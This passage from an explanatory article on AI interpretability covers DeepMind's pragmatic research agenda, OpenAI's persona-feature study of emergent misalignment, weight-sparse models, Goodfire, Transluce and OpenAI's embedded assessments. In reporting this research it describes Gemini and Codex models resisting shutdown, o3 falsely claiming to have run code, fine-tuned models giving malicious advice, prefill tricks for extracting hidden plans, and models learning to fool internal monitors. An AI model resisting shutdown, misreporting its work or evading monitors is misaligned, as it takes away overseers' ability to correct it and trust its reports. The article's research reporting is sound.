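The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve a model's internals. It did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using any interpretability tools. The explanation may not cover every model. Palisade, a research group,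 found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

This approach still includes basic science, within limits. Researchers can follow their curiosity in an area likely to matter, such as how reasoning models work, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether the idea is promising. By then they should have a prediction to test, even one as simple as "changing X will cause Y". Lindsey works more loosely. He told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful for finding one. The Sonnet experiment began when his group wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

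### Guarantees, and the objections

Nanda no longer shares Olah's hope of ruling out deception. In his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that superposition and the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. He doesn't think studying a model's behaviour can provide a guarantee either, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He would combine several imperfect safeguards. Interpretability could help test a model before release, monitor it in use and explain failures.

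Some readers of the team's post thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that major scientific discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. A rule that work should produce useful results within ten years would discourage that kind of research. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of ambitious interpretability the same week.

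The team concedes that the most important insights might come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. Rohin Shah, Nanda's colleague at DeepMind, added in the comments that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. This doesn't fully address the commenter's worry about the rare exceptions. The team's argument also depends on a guess about what other researchers are doing, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

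Another commenter questioned the preference for studying real models as they are. One effective way to extract a secret from a current model is to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. The commenter expected this to stop working as models became more capable and learned to recognize it, so a method could do well on today's proxy tasks but fail on the systems the team cares about. The commenter suggested artificially giving models this awareness and testing methods on them. According to the reply, this was reasonable for narrow, well-defined questions, but researchers probably could not count on findings from freely exploring an artificial model to apply elsewhere.

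A separate post, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, discusses how this practical work contributes to a broader plan for alignment. Ambitious interpretability could in principle show that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, which would transform the alignment problem, while pragmatic interpretability seems only to make existing safety methods somewhat better. Nanda largely accepts that description. In his December 2025 talk, he said that interpretability researchers would not solve safety by themselves but could help with many other parts of it. His example was a model caught putting a security hole in important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether it had done so deliberately or by mistake to decide what to do, and he thinks interpretability researchers can find this out without understanding the rest of the model.

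## OpenAI after Olah, and the startups Goodfire and Transluce

As of December 2026, OpenAI has not publicly named a current head of interpretability. The last known lead, Dan Mossing, was publishing with Anthropic by May 2026.

### The leads since 2020

It is unclear who, if anyone, ran interpretability at OpenAI right after Olah left. The next manager on record is William Saunders, who wrote in a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that he had helped turn an idea of Cammarata's into the project in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI then promoted him to manage a team of four, which built Transformer Debugger, a tool for switching off parts of a small language model and seeing how its next word changes. Saunders resigned in February 2024.

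Mossing, a former neuroscientist, was the first-named author of that tool. In an undated profile for MATS, he says he leads OpenAI's interpretability team and is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches". He probably held that role in 2025, when two of the team's main studies listed him last, a position often given to the senior author. The exact dates are not public.

One of those studies used existing tools to explain a specific safety problem, while in the other, Leo Gao led an attempt to build models that people could understand completely. Mossing co-wrote both, so although he preferred practical work, he was evidently willing to do the more ambitious kind too.

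### The persona feature

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

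They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, also made it misbehave in other areas. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. In its chain of thought, that model sometimes referred to having a "bad boy" persona.

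The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after the narrow training and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with the top features, one at a time, to see which ones affected its behaviour.

The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made such answers much less common.

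This may explain why narrow training had such broad effects. GPT-4o had already learned to represent this kind of character from its training text, and a character who gives harmful advice about cars would probably give harmful advice about money too. Strengthening that representation was apparently an easy way to fit the new examples.

The feature also worked as a warning sign. In some models trained on a mixture containing only a little bad data, it became more active even though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour in misaligned models, without requiring any interpretability.

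Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things like the persona feature, but a simpler method gave similar control. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, including Nanda, subtracted a normal model's average activations from a misaligned model's and used the difference as a steering direction. Removing that direction also suppressed emergent misalignment, even in models trained on other data. The autoencoder's main advantage was that researchers could see what its feature represented by looking up the passages that activated it. Neither method shows how the model gets from that representation to a particular answer.

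### Gao's sparse models

Gao had earlier led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 his group trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the features missed much of what the model used.

In November 2025, Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues tried training language models that would be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary language model can connect to thousands of others. This made it harder for the model to spread one concept across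 many neurons.

They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, replacing each removed part with its average activation. Whatever remained was the circuit for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

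One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing one must match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head, the part of the model that copies information between words, uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
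3. The attention head copies the second signal from there, and the model outputs the matching mark.

In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers found that it estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Correctly predicting an error is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description of it would be.

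A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable ordinary model. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao told MIT Technology Review that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might be possible within a few years. That model would still be far less capable than those whose behaviour safety teams most want to explain.

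A possible way around this is to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. The researchers trained "bridges" that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse counterpart at each layer. They could then change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. Their results are preliminary.

### Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Gao defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a small clue, and several wrong theories may fit all of them. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can expose assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks seeing inside a model matters most when behaviour can't settle the question, for example when a model might be pretending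 to share its developers' goals.

He also argues that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so a safety method that works now may stop working. Developers have a better chance of knowing which changes would break the method if they understand why it works.

The pragmatic camp worries that researchers with such a distant goal can't tell whether they are getting closer. Gao replies that they can measure how small a circuit is and how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour, and that both have improved. This is a fair answer for the tasks his group has studied. But deception, unlike closing a quotation, has no agreed correct output to test a circuit against, and progress on small circuits doesn't show that the method will scale to large models in time to be useful.

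### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the startup Goodfire in 2024. McGrath had helped start the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Cammarata joined from OpenAI, and Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, also joined.

According to Longterm Wiki, Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic joined the round, making its first direct investment in another company. Another round in February 2026 valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

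Goodfire wants to use interpretability to change models as well as explain them. Its staff told the podcast Latent Space that developers currently control a model mainly through its training data, and may teach it bad habits along with good ones. Goodfire hopes to see what is happening inside a model, edit it precisely and eventually guide its training.

In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data, described an example. Goodfire had studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. This training had improved Ai2's Olmo model overall but had also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" response encouraged the model to comply. The researchers could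 then change those pairs and test whether this reduced the safety problem while keeping the other improvements.

Goodfire also developed a way to predict changes in behaviour before a full training run. The method predicted a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no safety team would have thought to test for. Because it doesn't need a list of what to look for, it could also find dangerous changes. Goodfire used individual training examples and intermediate versions of the model, which the method needs. Ai2 publishes both, but an outsider would need special access to get them from a company such as OpenAI.

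If developers use interpretability during training to reward a model for looking good to an internal monitor, the model may learn to fool the monitor while continuing to behave badly. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath acknowledged that their training techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, but argued that researchers should still explore them because AI was advancing so quickly.

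### Transluce

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour and builds tools for public oversight. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, launched it in October 2024. Its early work continued research OpenAI had begun with GPT-2. Transluce trained a model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, and built an interface for searching the descriptions.

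One of its first examples was the model's error in ranking 9.11 above 9.8. The interface showed activity in neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. The model got the comparison right more often when the researchers switched off the Bible neurons.

Transluce had also worked with OpenAI before, when it tested a pre-release version of the o3 model in 2025. It found that o3 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop. That investigation relied on conversations with the model, and much of Transluce's later work also studies behaviour rather than internal mechanisms.

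### The talks about buying Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. The acquisition price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

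A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, added that the two companies had discussed an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An acquisition would have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI and given it a company that its rival Anthropic had helped fund.

Goodfire turned down the offer because it thought it could be more valuable in another way, according to Mowshowitz's account of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It is now working with OpenAI as an outside partner.

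### The two embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a lab with access to its internal models and records. Anthropic promised one in September 2026, with the access an employee would have, and Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix problems before the findings came out.

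OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transluce had set out its own terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those terms differ considerably from OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, which Mowshowitz quotes.

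| | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Monitor, debug and align training runs |
| Audience | OpenAI and the public | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers |
| Access | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | Model internals, which embedded researchers study with Goodfire's platform |
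| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Not mentioned in the description |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

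Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff who take part. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, since a company's unreleased models may be its most capable. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, will receive the full report without redactions.

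Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

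By 5 December another assessor, Apollo, was in dispute with OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Transluce could run into the same problem, because its terms also let OpenAI decide whether to grant further access.

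Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but says the arrangement with Goodfire looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, made a similar point about the whole programme. According to NPR, he wrote on X that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

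OpenAI's description largely supports Mowshowitz's reading. OpenAI says its researchers will use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements, as they would with findings from an in-house interpretability team. This may well make the models safer. For example, Goodfire could trace a problem to particular training data while there was still time to change it, as it did with Olmo. But an assessment meant mainly for the developer gives the public less of an independent check than one meant to produce a public report. How much outsiders learn will depend on what Goodfire publishes after OpenAI has removed confidential information.
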